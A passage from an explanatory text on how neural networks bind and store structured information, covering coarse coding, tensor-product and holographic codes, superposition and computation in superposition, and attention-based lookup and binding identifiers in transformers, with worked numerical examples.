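Overlapping zones make better use of the units. If each unit responds to any dot within a large circle, the dot must lie where the active units' circles overlap. For a fixed number of units in a *k*-dimensional space, precision grows with the radius of the zones to the power *k* − 1. Doubling the radius makes a code for six properties (*k* = 6) 32 times as precise. But if several dots fall in the same zones, the same pattern of active units could come from many arrangements of dots. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues recommend zones about as wide as the distance between the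 dots.

The binding problem also limits what a network can infer. *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture* (Holyoak and Hummel, 2000) gives the rule that if one person loves a second and the second loves a third, the first is jealous of the third. Suppose John loves Mary and Mary loves George. The overall similarity between these facts and the rule suggests only that somebody is jealous. To conclude that John is jealous of George, a system has to record that John is the first person and George the third.

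Holyoak and Hummel also describe a story-comprehension network that St. John trained in 1992 on a million short texts. The network was trained on stories in which people decided to go somewhere and then drove there. When it was given a story in which George decided to go to the airport, its output was typically that he drove to the restaurant or the beach, the destinations in its training stories. Holyoak and Hummel attribute the error to the network having no way to bind a new destination to the destination role. This was one small network, and today's language models complete such stories without difficulty.

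### Patterns that do the work of pointers

To look up John's father, the network has to represent John at the start and his father as the answer. If different patterns over the same units represent the two men, activating one pattern removes the other, and activating both at once produces a blend.

The simplest solution is to give each role its own group of units. To store the fact that chimpanzees like onions, the network puts the chimpanzee pattern in an agent group and the onion pattern in a patient group. This works for one fact at a time, but holding several facts at once requires several copies of the full set of groups.

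Hinton and colleagues proposed a more flexible scheme. The network first combines each part's identity with its role to make a new pattern, then represents the whole as the sum of these patterns. The pattern for "Robert as father" need not contain the pattern for Robert, as long as the network can recover Robert's full pattern from the whole and the role "father". Hinton and colleagues argue that such patterns are functionally equivalent to pointers. They let a system expand any part into a structure as rich as the original whole, and pack a whole into a compact form that can serve as a part of something larger. Hinton later called these compact forms reduced descriptions. Unlike an address, a reduced description depends on what it stands for, so similar wholes can have similar reduced descriptions, which a network can compare without unpacking.

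Following a pointer now means changing the state of the network. The network begins in John's full pattern, reads the filler of the father role, and expands it into Robert's full pattern, which replaces John's. The next step replaces Robert's with Henry's. The units work in parallel within each state, but the network goes through the states one at a time. Hinton and colleagues suggest that people may be serial symbol processors, with each symbolic representation corresponding to one state of a large network. They think this would explain why people seem able to process very few structures of the same kind at once, even though the brain is highly parallel. They report no experiment that tests this suggestion.

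### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave a general formula for combining an identity with a role. He began the work in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that connectionist networks could not represent structure properly. He calls the identity a filler and multiplies every number in the filler's vector *f* by every number in the role's vector *r*:

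(f ⊗ r)ᵢⱼ = fᵢrⱼ

If the filler has *n* numbers and the role has *m*, the result is a grid of *nm* numbers, with one unit for each. The whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

To read a role, the network takes the dot product of each row of the grid with a reading vector *u*. Because each row of f ⊗ r is a multiple of *r*, the result is

S u = (r₁ · u)f₁ + (r₂ · u)f₂ + …

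The result therefore includes every filler, weighted by the dot product of its role with *u*. Retrieving f₁ alone requires a *u* whose dot product is 1 with r₁ and 0 with every other role.

For "dog bites man", let the agent role be (1, 0) and the patient role (0.6, 0.8). The verb can have a role of its own in a third dimension, which doesn't affect the other two, so the example leaves it out. The two columns of the grid are

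first column: 1 × dog + 0.6 × man

second column: 0 × dog + 0.8 × man

Reading with the agent vector (1, 0) gives the first column, which is dog plus 0.6 times man. Part of the patient comes back with the agent because the role vectors overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. Reading with (1, −0.75) subtracts three quarters of the second column from the first, which cancels the man term and leaves only dog. Reading with (0, 1.25) gives only man.

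Suppose the dog pattern is (1, 0, 1) and the man pattern is (0, 1, 1). The columns and the plain sums are then

| Sentence | First column | Second column | Plain sum of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | (1, 0.6, 1.6) | (0, 0.8, 0.8) | (1, 1, 2) |
| man bites dog | (0.6, 1, 1.6) | (0.8, 0, 0.8) | (1, 1, 2) |

As with the word counts for the cat and the mouse, the plain sum is the same for both sentences. The tensor product gives them different but similar grids, whose cosine (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) is 0.85.

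Exact reading is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If each role vector has *m* numbers, at most *m* positions can therefore be read exactly. Exact reading is also sensitive to noise when roles are very similar. With two roles at an angle θ, each reading vector has length 1/sin θ, and random errors in the units grow by that factor. The factor is 1.25 here but would be about 7 if the roles' dot product were 0.99. Reading with the role vector itself is simpler because it doesn't require knowing the other roles, but the result also includes contributions from the fillers of any overlapping roles.

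If the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first column of the grid holds only the agent and the second only the patient, so each role has its own group of units. Smolensky shows that nearly all earlier connectionist codes for structure were special cases of the tensor product. For instance, NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, had a separate group of input units for each of seven letter positions.

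### Operating on a whole structure at once

A unit that reads one number of a filler computes a weighted sum with fixed weights. By the standard of explicitness based on weighted sums, then, the tensor product makes the filler of every independent role explicit. It also lets a network rearrange a structure without taking it apart. To turn "dog bites man" into "man bites dog", one computes two new columns from the old ones:

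new first column = 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second

new second column = 0.8 × first − 0.6 × second

The same four weights swap the agent and patient of any sentence, including one with words the network has never processed. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, this single operation turns "John loves the girl" into "the girl loves John" and back again. This shows that a network can have this ability, but not that training will produce it.

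Smolensky treats a stack in the same way. The item on top has role r₀, the next r₁, and so on. A linear operation on the roles removes the top item by changing r₀ to zero, r₁ to r₀, r₂ to r₁, and so on. Adding an item shifts the roles in the other direction and adds the new filler in role r₀. He constructs similar operations for the pairs from which Lisp builds its trees. He stresses that these are mathematical relations between patterns of activity, and that he doesn't want networks merely to imitate a serial program one step at a time.

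The grid can also be read in reverse, from word to role. Applying a vector that picks out "dog" to the grid for "dog bites man" returns (1, 0), the agent role. For a tree encoded this way, one such operation can find whether a word occurs anywhere, while a program that follows pointers has to visit the nodes one by one. If the word occurs in several places, the operation returns the sum of the roles for those places.

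### Capacity, nesting and chains

Ten registers hold ten items perfectly but cannot hold an eleventh, whereas a tensor product with random role vectors becomes unreliable gradually as items are added, which Smolensky calls graceful saturation. For random roles of *N* numbers, the average overlap between two roles is about √(2/(π(N − 1))), or 0.025 when *N* is 1,000. The tensor product can then store about 40 bindings before the sizes of the unwanted contributions add up to that of the right answer. Smolensky considers this estimate very conservative because contributions with opposite signs partly cancel.

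Adding two structures together brings back the binding problem. The sum of "dog bites man" and "cat bites mouse" is

(dog + cat) ⊗ agent + (man + mouse) ⊗ patient

which is also the sum of "dog bites mouse" and "cat bites man". It follows, by the argument used earlier for red and round things, that no weighted sum with a threshold can accept the first two sentences and reject the other two. Smolensky makes the same point with pairs of letters. His remedy is to define each role by what stands next to it, so that "dog" fills the role "biter of man". Such a role is itself a combination of two patterns, so it needs more units. It also creates new confusions: if a letter's role consists of its two neighbours, *aaa* and *aaaa* have identical codes.

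Each level of nesting multiplies the size of the code by *m*. If a whole clause fills a role in a larger clause, each of its *nm* numbers is multiplied by each of the *m* numbers for the new role, giving *nm*² numbers. With 100 numbers per word and three per role, one clause takes 300 numbers, a clause within a clause takes 900, five levels take 24,300, and ten levels take about 5.9 million. With pointers, ten levels take ten records of three cells each. The codes for words and clauses also differ in size, so a network needs separate units for each depth or a way to pad the shorter codes.

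Giving every position in a tree its own role leads to the same problem. A tree of pairs up to ten levels deep has 2,047 possible positions for a word, so each role vector needs at least 2,047 numbers for exact reading. A ten-level tree that branches on only one side uses 11 of those positions, but a tensor product still reserves units for all of them. Pointers take up space only for the parts that are present.

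Storing chains of links also takes far more memory with vectors than with symbols. One grid can hold all the directory's family links as the sum of father ⊗ child over every pair, with the child's pattern as the role. Reading the grid with John's pattern returns the pattern of his father, Robert, and reading it with Robert's returns that of his father, Henry. This is exact if the patterns are at right angles to one another, but a million such patterns need at least a million numbers each. The grid therefore needs at least 10¹² units, while a pointer field stores the same links in 20 million bits.

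The grid can be smaller if each step ends by replacing the answer with the stored pattern that best matches it. With random patterns of 10,000 numbers, the grid has 100 million units. The noise in each answer is then about ten times as long as the father's pattern, but the right father still scores about ten standard deviations above an unrelated person. However, each step now includes a search through a million stored patterns, or 10 billion numbers in all.

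### Does binding change what it binds?

Holyoak and Hummel object that a tensor product doesn't preserve the identity of its fillers. The cosine between two bindings is the product of the cosines of their parts:

cos(f ⊗ r, f′ ⊗ r′) = cos(f, f′) × cos(r, r′)

If the agent and patient roles are at right angles, John as agent and John as patient have a similarity of zero, although John is the same person in both. Opposite fillers in opposite roles have a similarity of 1, because the filler similarity of −1 times the role similarity of −1 is 1. In a written proposition, by contrast, John's name is the same in either role, and only its place in the list changes.

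Holyoak and Hummel prefer to bind by timing. To represent "John loves Mary", the units for John fire in step with those for "lover", while the units for Mary fire in step with those for "beloved". Swapping the pairings represents "Mary loves John", with the same units still representing John. Two bindings that share a filler, such as John, but have unrelated roles then have a similarity of one half, if the patterns are equally long and roles and fillers use separate units. Holyoak and Hummel cite some evidence of synchronised firing in the visual and frontal cortex. But the timing is lost when the activity stops, so they accept that long-term memory needs a fixed code and suggest that units for combinations could provide it.

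The objection is weaker if the rest of the network reads a role before using its filler, since exact reading returns the same vector for John from either role. It applies in full to any part of the network that works directly on the combined pattern. What such a part learns about John as agent carries over to John as patient only as far as the two role vectors overlap. In the example with dog and man, the overlap is 0.6, so 0.6 of the learning carries over. But the same overlap mixed 0.6 of man into the answer when we read the sentence with the agent vector. Overlap between roles therefore helps generalisation but causes interference, as in the earlier example with apes.

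### Holographic codes

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, introduced in 1991, prevent the growth in size by compressing the grid. The filler and the role have the same number of numbers, and so does their combination. With three numbers each, the nine products of the tensor become three sums:

t₀ = f₀r₀ + f₁r₂ + f₂r₁

t₁ = f₀r₁ + f₁r₀ + f₂r₂

t₂ = f₀r₂ + f₁r₁ + f₂r₀

In each term, the two subscripts add up to the subscript on the left, counting 3 as 0 and 4 as 1. This operation is circular convolution. A sentence's vector is again the sum of its bindings, and because it is the same length as a word's vector, it can fill a role in another sentence. Such vectors are a concrete form of Hinton's reduced descriptions.

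To recover a role's filler, one convolves the sentence with the role's numbers, keeping the first in place and reversing the rest, (r₀, r₂, r₁). This gives the filler convolved with a list of the role's dot products with shifted copies of itself. For a random vector with many entries and length 1, the unshifted dot product is 1 and the others are close to 0, so the result is the filler plus noise.

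With random vectors, the noise is about as long as the filler even when the code contains only one binding, and about 1.7 times as long when it contains three. Best-match clean-up can still identify the filler because the noise points in no particular direction. If the vectors have 1,000 numbers, the right word's score is about 16 standard deviations above an unrelated word's.

Holyoak and Hummel also criticise this compression, because many different grids produce the same compressed vector, so the vector alone does not determine the bindings. They are right, and this is why holographic codes depend on clean-up using a list of known fillers. The list supplies information that the compression discarded, and a filler that isn't on it can be recovered only as a noisy approximation.

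Researchers call codes of this kind vector symbolic architectures. Kanerva's version uses his random 10,000-bit words and makes the effect of nesting easy to calculate. Its binding operation puts a 1 wherever the filler and the role differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Binding the result with the role again recovers the filler exactly. Three bindings are combined into a sentence by taking the majority value at each bit. The sentence agrees with each binding at 75% of the bits, so reading the agent returns "dog" with 25% of its bits wrong. A best-match search can easily correct this many errors.

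If the sentence is nested inside another, extracting the inner sentence and then its word without a clean-up in between returns "dog" with 37.5% of its bits wrong. The true word's lead over an unrelated one falls from 50 standard deviations to 25 and halves again with each further level, reaching about 3 at the fifth. Each level also needs its own role words, because applying the same role twice cancels it. A clean-up after each reading restores the full signal, but the memory must then hold the embedded sentences as well as the words.

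In the table below, a filler has *n* numbers and a role in a tensor product has *m*. Clean-up searches a list of *M* known patterns.

| Operation | Pointers | Tensor products | Holographic codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact lookup | One read | *nm* multiplications, exact if the roles are linearly independent | About *n*² multiplications, or fewer with a fast algorithm, then *Mn* for clean-up, with some chance of error |
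| Following *k* links | *k* reads in order | *k* readings in order, with clean-up if the patterns overlap | *k* readings and *k* clean-ups in order |
| Nesting to depth *D* | One record per clause, and up to *D* addresses on a stack | *n* × *m*ᴰ units | *n* units at any depth, with a weaker signal at each level |
| Approximate matching | The program must visit and compare the contents, because addresses show no resemblance | *nm* multiplications per comparison of two clauses | *n* multiplications per comparison, with some noise |

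## How many pattern matches can a network run at once before they interfere?

Clean-up keeps only the best match, but a network can also use all the matches together. Hinton and colleagues say distributed representations let many partly fitting rules apply at once, each to the degree that it is relevant. In a simple version, each rule has a unit whose weights encode the rule's conditions. The unit's weighted sum measures how well the situation fits those conditions, and the unit supports the rule's conclusion with that strength.

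Suppose one rule concludes that an animal flies if it has feathers, has wings, is light and nests in trees. Another concludes that an animal doesn't fly if it has feathers, swims, is heavy and lives on ice. A gull has feathers, has wings, is light and swims. It meets three quarters of the first rule's conditions and half of the second's, so the total is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 in favour of flying.

A conventional rule-based program applies a rule only when the situation matches the rule's conditions exactly, so neither rule applies to the gull. Minsky describes the usual remedies. The programmer can add a rule for gulls, but each new rule is more likely to interact with the others in unexpected ways. The program can instead pick the closest-fitting rule, but then it needs a measure of similarity. If several rules fit equally well, it can take the first on the list, choose at random, or use other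 knowledge, such as which method worked in similar cases.

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard gave a biological argument for parallel matching in 1982. Neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, and people recognise a familiar object in a few hundred, so the brain has time for only about a hundred sequential steps, too few to test thousands of rules one after another. This is evidence against long serial searches but not against symbols, since a symbolic program with enough processors could also test all its rules at once. The argument also doesn't show how many matches can share the same units.

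### Coarse coding

The overlapping zones that locate a dot are a simple case of many units matching one input. Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding and measure its accuracy by the number of different codes the units produce as the dot moves a standard distance.

The code changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, which happens twice for each zone on its path. The dot passes through every zone whose centre lies within one radius *r* of the path. In a plane, those centres lie in a strip of width 2r. In *k* dimensions, they lie in a tube whose cross-section is proportional to rᵏ⁻¹. With *n* zones centred at random, the accuracy *a* is therefore

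a ∝ n rᵏ⁻¹

For example, a dot that crosses a square of side 1 containing 1,000 zones of radius 0.1 passes through about 200 of them, so its code changes about 400 times. If each of the 1,000 units had its own small cell instead, the grid would be about 32 cells wide, so the dot would produce only about 32 codes. With six properties the exponent is 5, so doubling the radius gave a factor of 2^5 = 32.

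Larger zones help because each unit is on more often and so conveys more information. A unit for one of 1,000 cells is on 0.1% of the time and conveys about 0.01 bits on average. A unit with a zone of radius 0.1 is on about 3% of the time and conveys about 0.2 bits. Larger zones therefore help only when features are sparse, meaning that few of the possible features are present at once. If features are so common that units with small cells would already be on half the time, larger zones can only make the code worse.

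Coarse coding also works only when neighbouring features should have similar effects. In the same square, two dots 0.02 apart share about 87% of their active units, so any weighted sum of those units tends to be similar for both. Hinton and colleagues say the method is useful when the right response to a feature is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. They think this is nearly always true of spatial tasks at a fine enough scale. They also warn that codes tend to become coarser as they interact, and suggest that units may have to inhibit one another to prevent this.

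### Word sets

The mapping from spelling to meaning does not satisfy the condition on neighbours, because words like "cat" and "cot" look alike but have unrelated meanings. Using one unit per word therefore seems the natural way to connect spelling to meaning. Hinton and colleagues chose this case to show that a distributed code can work even when the condition fails.

Their network has three layers. The first has units for letters in particular positions. Each unit in the second layer responds to a set of words, such as those that begin with "ca". The third layer has units for components of meaning, called sememes. Each word-set unit sends input to every sememe that belongs to any word in its set. A sememe turns on only if it receives input from all the active word-set units.

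All the correct sememes turn on, but others may do so by chance. Suppose that each word activates *u* word-set units, each set contains *w* words, and a given sememe belongs to a proportion *p* of all words. If the sememe does not belong to the current word, the chance that none of the other w − 1 words in a set has it is (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹. The sememe turns on falsely only if every active set contains at least one word that has it, which has probability

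f = (1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹)ᵘ

With 40 words per set and 10 active sets per word, the network has four times as many words as word-set units. It would therefore need 250 of these units for 1,000 words. With 1,000 sememes, the formula gives these results:

| Proportion of words with each sememe | Probability of a false sememe | Correct sememes per word | False sememes per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000013 | 10 | 0.01 |
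| 2% | 0.0023 | 20 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 50 | 222 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 100 | 763 |

The code works almost perfectly when each sememe belongs to 1% of words, and is useless at 10%.

A trained network can make fewer errors than the formula predicts. Hinton and colleagues trained a network with 20 word-set units on 20 words. Each of 30 sememes had a 20% chance of belonging to each word. If all the word sets were the same size and held at least two words, the formula would predict at least about one false sememe per word. After long training, the network produced exactly the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Training had adjusted individual weights, and connections among the sememe units pulled a nearly correct pattern towards a familiar one, much as in a Hopfield network.

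Removing one word-set unit slightly raised the error rate for several words, whereas removing a local unit would have lost one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a missing unit, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word. Hinton and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which someone shown the word "peach" may say "apricot". In another test, adding noise to the weights reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. Retraining the network on most of the words also substantially improved its performance on the rest, although words and meanings were paired at random. All the words share the same weights, so removing noise for some words removes it for the others.

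### Does distribution limit parallelism?

Minsky and Seymour Papert argued in the epilogue of *Perceptrons* that distributing representations across many units may make it harder to run tasks in parallel. Two unrelated tasks need separate groups of units. If each task has two subtasks, each subtask gets at most a quarter of the units, and further divisions soon leave almost none for each. If the tasks share units instead, their patterns interact. This interaction can be useful, for example when several constraints apply to the same answer, but they thought it would generally help only by luck. They expected the worst problems when a system must represent relations between similar kinds of parts, because these parts need the same units.

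Suppose the word-set network receives two words at once that share no word sets, so 20 word-set units are active. Few of either word's sememes will receive input from all 20, so the threshold must fall to 10 for both meanings to appear. A false sememe then turns on if at least 10 of the 20 sets contain a word that has it. When each sememe belongs to 1% of words, the probability of this is about 8%, compared with 0.0013% for a single word. The network would produce about 76 false sememes along with about 20 correct ones.

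If each sememe belongs to only 0.1% of words, the probability of a false sememe stays below one in a billion even with two words. Minsky and Papert were right that a second active pattern interferes with the first, but the damage depends on how sparse the patterns are. The network may be able to recognise a very large number of patterns, but only a few can be active at once. Sparsity does not solve the binding problem, so their concern about relations between similar parts remains. Even without any false sememes, the two meanings appear as one combined set.

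### Superposition

In the word-set network, each active unit belongs to many words. Superposition extends this idea from units to directions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). As *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes their model, the network compresses *n* features *x* into *m* numbers *h*, with m less than n, and then tries to reconstruct them:

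h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Training changes W and b to reduce the mean squared difference between y and x.

The smallest example stores two features in one number. Setting h = x₁ − x₂ puts the features in opposite directions, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The reconstruction is perfect when only one feature is active, but the features partly cancel when both are. If each feature is independently active with probability *p* and takes a uniformly random value between 0 and 1 when active, the expected squared error is p²/3. Using the number for the first feature alone leaves an error of about p/3 when p is small, because the network misses the second feature whenever it is active. At p = 0.01, superposition therefore reduces the error by a factor of about 100. At p = 1, superposition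 gives an error of 1/3, while keeping one feature and always guessing the average of the other gives 1/12.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, credit Elhage and colleagues with the first toy models that used superposition to achieve low error. The features in those models were sparse and differed in importance. *Emergent phases of superposition* explains that if a network represents no more features than it has dimensions, their directions can be at right angles. If it represents more, the directions must overlap, and even then it may leave some features out. Researchers later developed sparse autoencoders partly to find these overlapping directions.

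A large network can store far more features than it has dimensions. Suppose *k* features are active and each has a random direction in *d* dimensions. Reading one feature gives about 1 if it is active and 0 if it isn't, plus interference of typical size √(k/d) (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *The Ball and the Box*). With 10 active features and 1,000 dimensions, the interference is typically 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 is then five standard deviations above zero, so reading a million features produces about 0.3 false positives on average. Doubling the dimensions to 2,000 reduces that average to less than 0.000001. With *k* fixed, the number of features the network can store therefore grows exponentially with *d*, but doubling *k* requires doubling *d* to keep the interference the same.

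Li and colleagues also calculated how many dimensions are needed to read whether each pair of features is active together. A million features form about 500 billion pairs. With 10 active features and a threshold midway between the values for one and two active features, their formulas give about 2,190 dimensions to get every answer right with high probability, and about 2,580 to make the expected number of errors small. The best thresholds reduce these figures to about 1,370 and 1,520. The formulas are exact only in the limit of many features. Keeping the expected number of errors small takes more dimensions because errors come in groups. If an inactive feature has a high reading, its pairs with several active features can all be misread, so a few bad cases can produce most of the errors.

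These figures count only the dimensions of the stored vector. The complete network would also need one output unit for each pair, or 500 billion output units. The figures therefore measure how much information a few thousand numbers can hold, rather than how much a network with that many units can compute.

### Computing with many features at once

A network computes in superposition if it computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons. Hänni and colleagues studied the task of computing AND for every pair of *m* on/off features. One neuron per pair is enough, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, this method takes 499,500 neurons.

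Their more efficient design connects each neuron to a random set of features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it responds only when at least two features in its set are active. The average output of the neurons connected to both A and B then gives the AND of those two features. With 10,000 neurons and a 10% chance of each neuron connecting to each feature, A and B share about 100 neurons. If only A and B are active, all 100 output 1, so the average is 1. If A and an unrelated feature C are active, about 10 of the 100 neurons are also connected to C, so the average is about 0.1 instead of 0. If A and ten unrelated features are active, the average is about 1, the same as when only A and B are active. As with word sets, the method fails when too many features are active.

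For m input features with a fixed number active at once, the number of neurons needed to compute their ANDs grows only as a power of log m if each feature has its own unit, and roughly as √m if the features are in superposition. Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the same ANDs readable. Being able to read an AND from a layer therefore doesn't show that the network uses it.

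In a deep network, small errors can grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce the interference, much like the clean-up step in holographic codes. With these layers, a network of width *d* can imitate logical circuits of width about d¹·⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors, for almost all inputs on which few features are active at each step.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit on this kind of efficiency. The main idea is to count the functions a network can compute. If a network's weights take up *B* bits, they have at most 2ᴮ possible settings, so the network can compute at most 2ᴮ different functions. There are *m*! ways to connect *m* input features to *m* outputs one to one, so a network that can be set to compute any of them needs at least log₂(*m*!) bits.

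For a million features, this is about 18.5 million bits. If the weights form one square matrix with 8 bits each, the network needs at least 1,520 neurons. For a billion features, it needs at least 59,600, or about 39 times as many. Storing a billion features without computing on them takes only about 1.5 times as many dimensions as storing a million, because the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features. Adler and Shavit show that *n* neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features for tasks of this kind, including choosing which pairs of features to combine with AND. The limit still applies if the network makes mistakes on a fraction of inputs.

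Hänni and colleagues' smaller layer is consistent with this limit. It makes every AND available to a later weighted sum, but the weights that select particular ANDs are outside the layer. Adler and Shavit count those weights too, and they require the outputs to be in superposition again so that the next layer can use them.

They also designed a network that comes close to the limit. It computes *m′* chosen ANDs without error using about √m′ × log m′ neurons in a fixed number of layers. For inputs that take part in few ANDs, the network assigns each AND its own random set of neurons and sends both of its inputs there. Other inputs need different methods. With *v* active features, the bound on the number of neurons grows by a factor proportional to v2ᵛ log m, where v2ᵛ is 8 for two active features and 10,240 for ten. The width of the deep networks of Hänni and colleagues grows faster with m,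 at about m^(2/3), but only with the square of the number of active features.

### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

These designs show what weights can do, but training may not find such weights. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Its error was lower than that of a network that handles 50 of the inputs perfectly and ignores the rest.

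In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended feature of the design. A connection that bypassed the neurons leaked a little of each input into the other outputs, so the neurons also had to correct for this mixing. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing, up to a point, and disappeared when they removed the mixing. A network trained with mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without it.

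Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the bypass and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of their squares. An error of 1 counts as much as 100 errors of 0.1 under squares, but as much as 10,000 of them under fourth powers, so ignoring some inputs completely raises the loss far more. The network trained on squares learned half of the 100 inputs and ignored the others, while the one trained on fourth powers learned all of them about equally well. Ignoring half would have made its loss about 28 times as high. All the other exponents above 2 that they tried also spread the error evenly.

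The trained network uses a code much like word sets. Each input strongly activates five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto the neurons of another input that uses the same number of neurons, the second input's output was always the largest. The network also makes its outputs slightly too small, which limits how much an active input leaks into the outputs for inactive ones. A hand-designed code with little overlap between inputs came within about 12% of the trained network's loss.

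This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but only for a single-layer network with two active inputs on average and an unusual training objective. Evidence from other small networks is mixed. Adler and Shavit report that, in follow-up work, they found small networks trained in the standard way that used their method of giving each AND a set of neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a network to compute every AND and found dense circuits. It restricted the number of neurons but not the number of weights, so the network did not approach the theoretical limits.

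The evidence from language models is indirect so far. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which small changes to an activation vector had little effect on the output. They regard this as weak evidence that the model corrects errors, which a deep network computing in superposition would need to do. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites later perturbation experiments on large language models that suggest error correction for specific features.

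## How do trained transformers look up items in their context?

When the word-set network received two words at once, their meanings blended because the words used the same units. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so two words don't have to share one pattern. It uses attention to find the right vector among what may be thousands.

### Attention as a lookup

Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query *q* from the vector at the current position. It also computes a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ* from the vector at every position up to the current one. If each key has *d* numbers, the head's output is

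sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

The scores *s* measure how well each key matches the query, and the softmax in the second line turns them into weights.

Suppose the values are the birth years of John, Robert and Henry from the directory (1990, 1962 and 1935), and the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is about 1978, which matches none of the three years. If the query is five times as long, the scores become 10, 5 and 0. John's weight rises to 0.993 and the output to 1989.8, which rounds to his birth year. The same formula blends the values when the scores are close and returns almost exactly the highest-scoring value when they are far apart.

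The score gap needed to pick out the right token grows slowly as the list gets longer. If *n* other tokens all score *g* below the right one, the right token gets a weight of 1/(1 + n exp(−g)). To reach 0.99, the gap must be 4.6 with one other token, 11.5 with a thousand and 18.4 with a million. With a thousand other tokens, a gap of 5 would give the right token only 13% of the weight.

Similar items are harder to tell apart. Suppose all keys have the same length, the query points in the same direction as the correct key, and keys perpendicular to it score 11.5 lower. A competing key whose cosine with the correct key is 0.9 scores only 1.15 lower and gets about a quarter of the attention weight.

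The kind of lookup depends on what the keys encode. Keys that encode meaning give a best-match search, while keys that encode a label can work like addresses. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes two kinds of label familiar from programming. A pointer refers to a position in the sequence, and an identifier is a tag that two related tokens share, like an ID number in a database. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) also compares attention to the memory addressing of symbolic computers, because information at one position can direct attention to another.

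### Memory of a fixed size

Keeping a key and a value for every token takes a lot of memory. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 768 numbers for a token's keys and 768 for its values, so every token adds 18,432 numbers. A recurrent network instead keeps a state of fixed size and updates it after each token. It does the same amount of computation per token however long the text is, while a transformer has more keys to compare at each step as the text grows.

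A fixed-size state limits how much text a network can copy. A state of *B* bits has at most 2ᴮ settings, so it can distinguish at most that many texts. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits. A state of 10,000 numbers with 16 bits each can therefore hold at most about 10,000 random tokens, even if the network uses every bit perfectly. A transformer adds new slots with each token, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

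In associative recall, a model is given a list of paired items and must then produce the partner of one of them. A simple recurrent design stores the pairs in a grid, the sum of value ⊗ key over all pairs, like the one that held the directory's family links. With *n* pairs and random keys of *d* numbers, reading the grid returns the right value plus noise about √(n/d) times as long as that value. For *d* = 128, the noise is half as long as the value with 32 pairs and 2.8 times as long with 1,000. Attention can use the same 1,000 keys to retrieve the value almost exactly, provided the query vector is long enough.

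A recurrent network can do better if the question comes before the list and it learns to store only the pair it will need. If the question comes afterwards, any pair might be needed, so the network can't safely discard any of them. Ordinary text is also more predictable than random tokens, so we can't infer from the counting limit how much worse recurrent models do in everyday use. Griffiths and colleagues state only that transformers learn long-range dependencies better than the recurrent networks previously used for language.

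### Induction heads and binding identifiers

Induction heads were an early example of lookup that researchers found in trained transformers. When a token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and predicts that same token. In the text "Wannier 1941 … Wannier", a head in an earlier layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the vector at "1941" records that "Wannier" came before it. The second "Wannier" produces a query that matches this record, and the induction head copies "1941". The head searches by similarity of token identity, so if "Wannier" has occurred with several different years, they all match equally well and the head returns a mixture of them.

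Adjacency is no help when related words are far apart. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds one identifier to the vectors for Alice and France and another to those for Bob and Thailand:

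vector at "Alice" = Alice + b₁   vector at "France" = France + c₁

vector at "Bob" = Bob + b₂   vector at "Thailand" = Thailand + c₂

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose identifier matches his. Addition avoids the binding problem here because each word has its own vector.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30b. They estimated the difference between the two identifiers by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the identifiers without changing the words. The table gives the share of answers that still matched the original text.

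| Identifiers swapped | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set reversed the answers, and swapping both restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The identifiers also partly carried over between tasks. In a version with three people, identifiers from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own identifiers and 33% for guessing.

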